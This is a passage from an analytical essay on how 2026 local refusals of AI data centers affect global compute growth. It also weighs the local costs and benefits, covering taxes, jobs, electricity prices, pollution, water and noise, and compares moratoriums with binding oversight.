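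This figure covers chips delivered worldwide, whether or not anyone has switched them on. If a town refuses a site, the company that wanted it may take a year or more to cut its chip orders. We therefore can't infer much from strong chip sales in 2026 about the effect of that year's refusals.

In November, Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. An agent often works through long documents or large amounts of code, so its speed depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. Newer chips have improved more in memory speed than in calculation speed. The 4.6-fold figure therefore measures growth in useful work for one kind of task, and would overstate the growth in compute for training. Some buyers now also want a measure of useful work relative to power,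 and Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tests how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt.

JLL's record figure of 25 GW for North America in the first half of 2026 measures demand for data center space. Steele calls it "absorption," which in commercial property usually means growth in occupied space. But tenants can't have moved into 25 GW in six months, since running every AI chip sold in the world through 2025 would take only about 30 GW by Epoch AI's estimate. The total probably includes space reserved in unfinished buildings, because most tenants who signed in 2026 were contracting for delivery in 2028. The figure was twice that of a year earlier, which is evidence of how much companies want to build rather than how much compute they have.

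### How late the compute arrives

A shortfall in compute can be expressed as a delay. Suppose compute grows by a factor of g every year, and refused sites remove a fraction f of it. The world then has (1 − f) times the compute it would otherwise have had. To reach the level it should already have reached, compute must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − f). The time this takes, d, satisfies g^d = 1/(1 − f), so in years:

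d = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year (g = 2.5), a 10% shortfall delays compute by 1.4 months and a 25% shortfall by 3.8 months. A 50% shortfall would delay it by nine months, the time compute takes to double.

| Share of compute missing | Delay if compute grows 1.5-fold a year | Delay at 2.5-fold | Delay at 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 months | 0.7 months | 0.4 months |
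| 10% | 3.1 months | 1.4 months | 0.8 months |
| 25% | 8.5 months | 3.8 months | 2.3 months |
| 50% | 20.5 months | 9.1 months | 5.5 months |

These delays are short only because compute is growing fast. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the same shortfall would cause delays more than twice as long.

The formula also assumes that the shortfall stays the same. If opposition instead lowered the growth rate from 2.5-fold to 2.3-fold a year, the world would fall another 1.2 months behind every year. After five years, it would be six months behind and have about a third less compute than expected. A permanent and growing loss of sites would therefore matter much more than one bad year of cancellations.

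The $260 billion of cancellations that Heatmap counted in 2026 represents about 22 GW. If all 22 GW would have opened alongside the 66 GW under construction, the cancellations cut North America's new capacity by a quarter and delay the region's compute by 3.8 months. The global delay is shorter because other countries keep building. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72%. If that share holds for new capacity, the cancellations cut new global capacity by 18% and delay the world's compute by 2.6 months.

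This is a high estimate. It leaves out data centers already running and assumes that every canceled project had power, money and a customer. Peter Freed, formerly of Meta, expects only about a tenth of projects in progress to be completed. If only a tenth of the canceled projects would have been completed, the global delay would be about nine days. But the $260 billion excludes projects with no public price and projects that opposition delayed but didn't stop, so nine days could be too low.

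### Whether a refused site reduces the total

To add compute, a company needs chips, a building with power, and the money to pay for both. If chips are the scarcest of these and a town refuses a site, the company can install the same chips elsewhere, so total compute doesn't fall. Nor does it fall if power is scarcest and the refused site could not have gotten any. Total compute falls when a town refuses a site that could have had power and no other such site is available.

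There is good evidence that chip shortages limited the supply of compute in 2026. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) attributes them to shortages of memory and of packaging, the process that joins a processor and its memory into one unit. In June, these shortages were affecting cloud prices and companies' access to chips. Local rezoning votes do not affect the supply of memory or packaging.

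Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider power the main constraint on the growth of compute. One Wall Street analyst told them that "power rules everything right now," and that anyone with power for a chip would find a customer. They calculate that a company should be willing to pay at least twice the American price of electricity to open a data center a year sooner.

Rents for data center space fit this less well. They have risen about 9% a year since 2020, and Steele reports a similar pace in 2026, even though only 1% of space was vacant. A severe shortage of powered buildings should push rents up faster. JLL attributes the steady pace to developers keeping prices competitive to secure tenants years in advance. That may be right, but it would also mean that today's rents partly reflect deals made before the latest refusals.

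Estimates of data center construction conflict on whether there will be enough buildings for new AI chips. If compute grows 2.6-fold in a year and each megawatt supports 40% more of it, the power needed grows about 1.9-fold (2.6 ÷ 1.4). The world had 30 GW at the end of 2025, so it would need about 26 GW more in 2026, including about 19 GW in the United States if the US share stays at 72%. In June, Jefferies found only 12 GW under construction there and due to open that year, which suggests a shortage of buildings. But if JLL's 66 GW takes two years to build, it would supply about 33 GW a year, far more than the chips need.

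Counts of data center construction differ too much to show how much opposition slows the growth of compute, and nobody outside the companies can check directly yet. Epoch AI estimates that its database of individual data centers covers about 46% of the AI compute deployed worldwide, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Outsiders can't tell how many of the chips missing from the database are in storage.

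Knuhtsen and colleagues write that requests for large grid connections in the United States passed 500 GW by December 2025 and 1,000 GW by June 2026. The vast majority are speculative, but the rest still give a company that loses a site many others to consider. JLL found that 77% of the capacity under construction was in newer markets such as West Texas, Ohio, Louisiana and the Carolinas. Developers went there mainly for energy and friendlier local governments, so some of the compute refused elsewhere has probably gone there too.

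Sites with power are much rarer. San Marcos and Montour County each refused land near a power station. Refusals at places like these are more likely to reduce total compute, as are state orders that stop finished sites from connecting. Data Center World's *Data Center Digest* reports BloombergNEF's estimate that the Texas audit put 49.8 GW at risk, or about a fifth of the American pipeline. Much of that capacity will not be built soon, if ever. The 17 sites that had completed every other step would have added only about 1.3 GW in their first year, but this was real compute that could not be moved elsewhere at short notice.

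A shortage of capital could also limit the growth of compute. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, asks whether there is enough capital for everyone's plans. Three months earlier, JLL had described lending as plentiful, with $250 billion of AI-related bonds issued in half a year. If capital does run short, canceling one project will leave more money for others, and opposition will have even less effect on total compute.

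For 2026 and 2027, most refusals have probably moved compute to other sites without reducing the total, because the refused projects were at an early stage and usually had no power. This is less certain for 2028 and later, when chipmakers may have fixed their shortages and today's refusals will have left fewer sites to choose from.

### Is there a shortage of compute at all?

Amazon's statements suggest that computing capacity is scarce. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in late 2026 that large blocks of committed capacity at its cloud business were mostly sold out through 2027, and that customers had already taken part of 2028. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) adds that Amazon was holding some capacity back for customers who rent by the hour and for Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Users nonetheless reported trouble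 renting even ordinary servers at short notice, and similar problems at other cloud companies. If those reports are right, AI chips can't be the only bottleneck. Amazon does have a reason to emphasize scarcity, since doing so encourages customers to sign long contracts early.

Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. In May, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The estimate ranged from 500 million tokens a second for requests with very long inputs to 20 billion for short ones. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so a shortage would appear first in long requests, which agents often make.

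Epoch AI estimated that the supply of compute was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples every year. If local opposition cut supply by 10%, the ratio would rise by about as much as it already does every five weeks. The demand figures are rough, though, and one of them extrapolates from heavy use by engineers at Apple and Meta to every software engineer who uses AI daily. Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of the best models for people willing to pay, and to push everyone else toward smaller and cheaper ones.

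Other evidence from the end of the year points toward a surplus of compute, at least for some companies. Brokers told The Information that some startups had quietly begun looking for ways out of commitments they no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, reports that Anthropic handed back chips and that SpaceX cut the rent on its Nvidia Blackwell chips by almost 30%, from $15.50 to about $11.

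A cloud company can be sold out while some of its chips sit idle, because customers who have signed contracts may not use all the servers they rented. Spare chips under one company's contract also don't help another company that needs a large cluster in one place. But if chip rents keep falling, each refused site will reduce AI companies' compute by less than it seemed to in the summer, because they could rent existing chips instead.

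### Who runs short first

A shortage first affects customers without long-term contracts, including small AI startups and ordinary businesses, which typically need 0.5 to 3 MW. JLL found that even these businesses were struggling to find space because of competition from hyperscalers. A town that refuses a hyperscaler's 250 MW campus may therefore make it harder for a hospital or an insurer elsewhere to rent servers.

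Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips, made up 11% of tenants' demand in 2026, compared with 59% for hyperscalers. Neoclouds have fewer spare sites than hyperscalers and pay more to borrow. Steele reports that interest rates on construction loans are about 2 to 3 percentage points higher for projects whose tenants lack a strong credit rating. That adds $60 million to $90 million a year on the $3.0 billion of land, building and power equipment for a 250 MW data center, so a neocloud can't afford to wait as long as a hyperscaler.

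AI labs that lease compute depend on other companies' sites. These labs directly account for only 7% of tenants' demand, but they also rent from hyperscalers, so their real share is higher. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the total computing power of chips sold is growing. If that continues, the labs will need a growing share of all compute and will notice any shortfall quickly.

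They may be able to get that share by outbidding others. Epoch AI calculates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, the work of the few companies developing the most advanced models. A well-funded leading lab can buy capacity that other users would otherwise get, so the shortage would affect those users instead of the most advanced models.

Very large training sites are the hardest to replace because few places can supply hundreds of megawatts to a single site. The largest site in June 2025, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, almost four times the record of the previous August. The record has been doubling every seven months, so a lab that had to settle for a site half as large as the biggest would be about seven months behind. Companies can reduce this risk by splitting a project across several sites, as Meta has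 with Prometheus.

### How much could move abroad

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared ten countries using a financial model of a 100 MW AI data center. A typical project takes 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A year's delay costs the American data center about $550 million over its life, or 5.5% of its value. At the same cost per megawatt, a 250 MW data center would lose $1.4 billion, which is within the range given by the earlier section's formula for a late delay.

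If every American project took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. That would give companies a good reason to build abroad. The model may overstate that incentive because it assumes nearly $200 million of revenue a month, which per megawatt is more than twice what CoreWeave earned in late 2025.

The model also leaves out early land-use permitting, where residents have the most influence. A refusal at that stage affects only one site, and moving to another state usually saves a developer more time than starting again overseas.

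The Emirates have also become a riskier place to build. After the war between the United States and Iran began, the price of insurance against war damage rose nineteen-fold to $5 million for every $100 million of coverage, by one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's data center there. In the model, a six-month delay and higher costs put the Emirates slightly behind the United States, and a longer war puts them in sixth place.

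Other countries would struggle to take on much American demand quickly. Since 2022, the United States has received 72% of AI compute, China about 10%, and all other countries 18%. If a tenth of new American capacity moved to countries other than China, they would have to build about 40% more than they do now. The large AI data centers publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than the one in New Carlisle.

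Some of these countries are building data centers. Data Center World lists a 300 MW site in Armenia and plans in Australia for 240 MW in Melbourne, 144 MW in Sydney and more than 250 MW elsewhere. Together these total a little over 0.9 GW, about 1.4% of the capacity under construction in North America. Nothing suggests that any of them replaced an American project.

American labs might also gain capacity from new US rules that restrict Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Parekh expects the rules to free chips and data center space for labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the short term. This would be a one-time gain, whereas local refusals in the United States could continue for years.

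## Are these costs a loss to society, or harms that residents would otherwise bear?

The costs are partly a loss to society and partly harms that residents would otherwise bear, but both are smaller than the people who emphasize them suggest. Most refusals have moved projects rather than ended them, so society has lost little AI capacity. A refusal spares the neighbors noise and sometimes polluted air, but it does much less to hold down power prices or greenhouse gas emissions, because the data center will affect both wherever a company builds it.

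### Taxes, jobs and AI

The best evidence for building data centers comes from Loudoun County, Virginia. The county expected about $1.3 billion in data center revenue in 2027, according to Henrico Citizen's *As Va. officials weigh data center pushback*, or roughly $3,000 for each of its 440,000 residents. Data centers pay 45% of all local taxes there, according to the civic group Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). They also use few public services. PW Perspective's *New NVTC Report on Data Center Impact on Virginia’s Economy* gives an industry estimate of $26 in tax for every dollar of local services, compared with rarely more than $4 for factories and other developments.

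*Workloads Watts Where They Land Data Center Shifts* (Rizer, 2025) calculated that the county's tax cuts since 2012 save the average homeowner about $3,531 a year. That is probably too high, because it applies the old tax rate to today's home values, and counties often lower the rate when values rise, with or without data centers.

Few counties can expect as much. Loudoun's industry grew up around an early internet exchange in the 1990s, according to City Journal. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that data centers provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in the five Virginia localities with mature markets in fiscal 2023. Tax rates explain some of the gap. A data center with $150 million of taxable computer equipment would pay $10.8 million over five years in one Virginia county and only $0.4 million in another.

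States often give up revenue too. Virginia's sales tax exemption saves the industry about $1.6 billion a year. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a university policy brief, reports that the state gets back about 48 cents of each dollar it exempts, and so loses about 52. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* gives the same figure for Virginia and a range of 52 to 70 cents across the few states that have measured the loss. Taxpayers across the state pay for the exemption, while a few counties collect most of the property tax.

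JLARC estimated that the data center industry supports 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, most of them (59,000) from the construction phase. About 1,500 people work on a building at the busiest point of construction, but only about 50 work there once it opens. Google's two data centers in Loudoun created around 150 direct jobs, according to Fortune's *Data center boom driving residents out* (2024). The Northern Virginia Technology Council, a business group, gives a higher statewide total of 112,000 jobs for 2025 (NVTC, 2026).

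Both totals include jobs at suppliers, and models of this kind generally don't subtract the work people would have found elsewhere. Electricians are in short supply, so many of them would probably have been building something else. Still, steady construction has value even if each job is temporary. An electrical workers' union told JLARC that its apprenticeship classes had grown from 300 people to 500, and many workers can now move to another project without leaving the state.

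Supporters of rapid AI development care more about what the computers will do. Scientific discoveries and cheaper services would benefit people far from the site, and a local council has no reason to count those benefits. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that many members of Congress from both parties also fear a national pause would let China catch up. The argument about China is much stronger against a national freeze than against a county's refusal. Even on the high estimate, all of the cancellations in 2026 would delay growth in the world's compute by less than three months.

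The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, doubts that the benefits will appear at all. It cites the consultancy Bain's estimate that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to make the construction profitable.

### Who pays for the power

Opponents argue that developers keep the profits while other people pay for power lines and live with dirty air and noise. On this view, a refusal makes the developer face an existing burden rather than creating a new one, and the threat of refusal can lead to a better project. Project Jupiter's switch to fuel cells is one example, though permitting problems also played a part.

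Rogelberg cites studies showing that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. The range comes from research by Jeremiah Johnson and colleagues, which NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026) summarizes. They modeled the cheapest way to meet hourly demand in 26 regions of the American grid, with and without growth in data centers and cryptocurrency mining. The range covers the national average increase across scenarios, but the increase reached 57% in some regions.

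These increases are in the wholesale price, which is what power plants receive and only part of a household's bill. If wholesale power makes up half the bill, the national increase would be 3% to 15%. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models a rise in the wholesale price from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour. That adds about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for residential customers, or about $10 a month for a home using 900 kilowatt-hours. The study also found that higher wholesale prices add more to household bills than new transmission does. A company that pays for its own power lines may therefore cover only the smaller part of what it adds to those bills.

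JLARC found that Virginia's data centers were paying their full cost of service in 2024, which is more favorable to them than the Union of Concerned Scientists' finding on transmission lines in the wider region. But JLARC also expected growth to raise other customers' costs. According to GMU CARE, JLARC estimated that a typical household would pay an extra $7 to $23 a month by 2030 and $14 to $37 by 2040, before inflation. The low figures assume that the state meets only half of the demand for new data centers.

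*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimated that data centers reduced the average residential customer's rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. A grid has large fixed costs, so a new customer can lower everyone's average price as long as there is spare capacity. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, an institute funded largely by electric utilities.

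Developers may choose states where power is getting cheaper, which would make data centers look better for electricity bills than they are. To avoid this, Watten and colleagues predicted each state's data center growth from the length of its highways in the 1947 interstate plan, which shouldn't directly affect power prices after accounting for population and economic output. Highway length predicts data center growth only moderately well, so the researchers used a test designed for that problem, which still ruled out an increase in rates.

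Their data end in 2024, and they warn that supply shortages could reverse the effect. *AI for AI* (2026) shows how that might happen in Texas, where data center demand would roughly double the wholesale price within a decade if supply didn't respond. Investors also have a reason to build too little, because each new power plant lowers the price that their existing plants earn. The effect may already have reversed in the PJM region. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy's review, notes that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found no general link between growing demand and rising rates except in PJM. So data centers could raise rates by 2030 even if they lowered them in the past.

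Part of a price increase is a transfer from households to the owners of existing power plants rather than a loss to society. Households still bear the cost, and when a community refuses a data center, much of that cost moves elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues found that spreading data centers more widely reduced the worst regional increases but barely changed the national average.

### Pollution, water and noise

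*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates that the roughly 2,800 data centers running in 2025, including ordinary cloud facilities and cryptocurrency mines, cause $25 billion a year in environmental and health costs. Muller attributes only about $3.7 billion of that to AI, and estimates that planned data centers of all kinds would add another $21 billion. Rogelberg also reports the $25 billion, but as a projection of what the growth of AI infrastructure could cause.

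Muller estimated each site's yearly electricity use, assuming that it ran at 55% of capacity, and multiplied this by the average emission rate of power plants in the region. Muller then used a health model to estimate early deaths from the air pollution, and valued each death at about $10 million and each ton of carbon dioxide at about $190. The total was $24.6 billion, with $20 billion from greenhouse gases and $4.6 billion from air pollution. It would fall to $9.9 billion if carbon dioxide were valued at $50 a ton, or rise to $33.6 billion if the sites ran at 75% of capacity.

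Residents near a data center bear only a small part of the damage its pollution causes. At Muller's rates, a 250 MW campus running at full load all year in Virginia would cause about $200 million of damage. About $40 million of that is from air pollution, spread over many counties and states, and the rest is climate damage, spread over the whole world. If the developer moved the campus to Iowa, where the grid is dirtier, the damage would rise to about $330 million. In Oregon it would fall to about $145 million. A refusal can therefore raise or lower total pollution, depending on where the project goes.

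On-site power can do much more harm locally. EESI's *Data centers are hotbeds of health risks* cites a study, prepared for an environmental group, of gas turbines at one Loudoun data center. The study estimated that the turbines would cause $53 million to $99 million a year in health damage if they emitted all the fine particles their permit allows. Actual emissions may be lower.

National forecasts of health damage are higher than Muller's estimate of $4.6 billion for 2025, which implies roughly 460 deaths. Caltech's *Air Pollution and the Public Health Costs of AI* reports that researchers at Caltech and UC Riverside projected as many as 1,300 early deaths a year by 2030 and public health costs of nearly $20 billion.

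Averages are less useful for water because use varies widely between data centers. GMU CARE reports that about 83% of Virginia's data centers use no more water than a large office building, and that the whole industry accounts for less than 0.5% of the state's water withdrawals. But a single data center can use as much water as a city of 50,000 people, according to the AI Now Institute. A dry town therefore needs to know how much water its particular data center would use.

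None of the national damage estimates includes noise, the most local harm. JLARC found that a third of Virginia's data centers are near homes, although most don't generate complaints. The data centers' constant low hum rarely breaks noise ordinances, which usually target loud, short disturbances and carry a maximum civil penalty of $500.

### When a refusal is worth it

Suppose that each year a data center would be worth $50 million to its owner and customers, after all their costs except local tax. It would also do $20 million of harm to the town's residents and pay the town $5 million in tax. The town would be $15 million worse off, so it refuses. But society as a whole loses $30 million a year, which is the $50 million benefit minus the $20 million harm. The tax doesn't change that total because it only moves money from the company to the town.

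Compensation could have left everyone better off. If the company had paid another $20 million, the town would have come out $5 million ahead, and the company and its customers would still have gained $25 million. If the harm had been $60 million, the company could not have afforded to pay enough, and refusing would have been efficient.

The company may also have another site. In the last two rows below, building in the next county costs it $5 million more a year.

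| Outcome, in millions of dollars a year | Value to owner and customers | Harm to neighbors | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built here, moderate harm | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Built here, severe harm | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Built in the next county, same moderate harm | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| Built in the next county, farther from homes | 45 | 8 | 37 |

If the developer can build at a second site, the first town's refusal costs society only $5 million when the harm is the same in both places. If the second site is farther from homes, the refusal leaves society $7 million better off. A choice between two sites is probably closer to what happens in practice than a choice between building and not building.

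The 250 MW campus in the earlier example would earn about $500 million a year in profit, compared with about $200 million of pollution damage in Virginia. On those figures, it would be worth building somewhere, even before counting what AI users gain beyond the price they pay. A less profitable campus might not be. This comparison doesn't establish whether a particular neighborhood is the right place for a campus.

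### Why the two sides rarely make a deal

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can settle such conflicts by bargaining if their rights are clear and negotiating takes little time or money. Data center disputes seldom meet those conditions. Nondisclosure agreements can keep residents, and sometimes local officials, from learning who wants to build and how much power and water the data center would use. Without that information, residents can't estimate the harm or work out how much compensation to ask for.

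They may also doubt that a company will keep its word. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that companies' promises on electricity prices and sustainability are voluntary and that communities can't effectively verify them. Residents who expect a company to break a promise will place little value on it, however generous. A court-enforced agreement like the one in Saline Township reduces that problem.

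The people who gain from data centers are often not the people who bear the harms. Muller found that Virginia's data centers cause nearly 18% of the national damage but produce less than 3% of the industry's economic output, while California's cause 2% of the damage and produce 37% of the output. Within a county, everyone may share a tax cut, but only the nearest households hear the cooling fans. Even Loudoun, which collects more tax than any of its neighbors, paused new approvals for 12 months in November 2026 (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*).

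A state can charge data centers for some of the harm without waiting for a bargain. Virginia has created a rate class for customers of 25 MW or more, who must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for and 60% of the generation. Since July 2026 it has also taxed data centers' electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $11 per megawatt-hour. Muller estimates the damage at $92 per megawatt-hour, about $19 of it from air pollution. The tax revenue mainly funds core state services, according to Great Falls Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*, so it doesn't compensate the people who live beside a data center.

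### Oversight or restriction

Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that moratoriums can't replace lasting oversight. They don't reduce demand for computing power or stop projects already under way. Brookings would instead require more disclosure, use audits and community benefit agreements to hold developers to their promises, and turn voluntary pledges on electricity bills into binding rules. It accepts that a moratorium can help if officials use the time to collect data and negotiate, but warns that broad bans could damage the digital economy. A broad ban can also block projects that residents want. Governor Mills vetoed Maine's proposed freeze because it didn't exempt a project with strong local support.

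The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, by contrast, recommends that towns prohibit or restrict data centers where they can, and that any moratorium last at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part. It also recommends that states repeal or limit tax breaks. Groton, Connecticut, followed the sequence AI Now favors, with a one-year moratorium on larger data centers and then a permanent size limit.

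The AI Now Institute disputes Brookings's point about demand, arguing that companies are building for projected demand rather than demonstrated need. But it accepts that a local ban can push a project into a neighboring area with weaker rules. When xAI met resistance in Memphis, it took a project across the state line into Mississippi. Many of the same people would breathe the pollution, but they had no vote there. The institute wants to restrict data centers across whole states, and ultimately nationwide, until protections are in place. That would stop projects from moving to a neighboring area, but it would also block those whose benefits exceed their harms, including some that local residents want.

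It responds to the case for oversight by arguing that regulators tend to put economic development first, and that the industry has fought rules in Georgia and Ohio meant to keep other customers from paying its costs. A pause gives officials bargaining power. In Ohio, the utility AEP stopped connecting new data centers until July 2025, when regulators approved a tariff that makes large ones pay for most of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it.

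Virginia, by contrast, adopted its rate class and electricity tax without a statewide moratorium, which supports Brookings's view that binding rules don't require one. But the tax followed years of local opposition and a budget fight that nearly shut down the state government. Lawmakers might not have acted if the opposition had been weaker.
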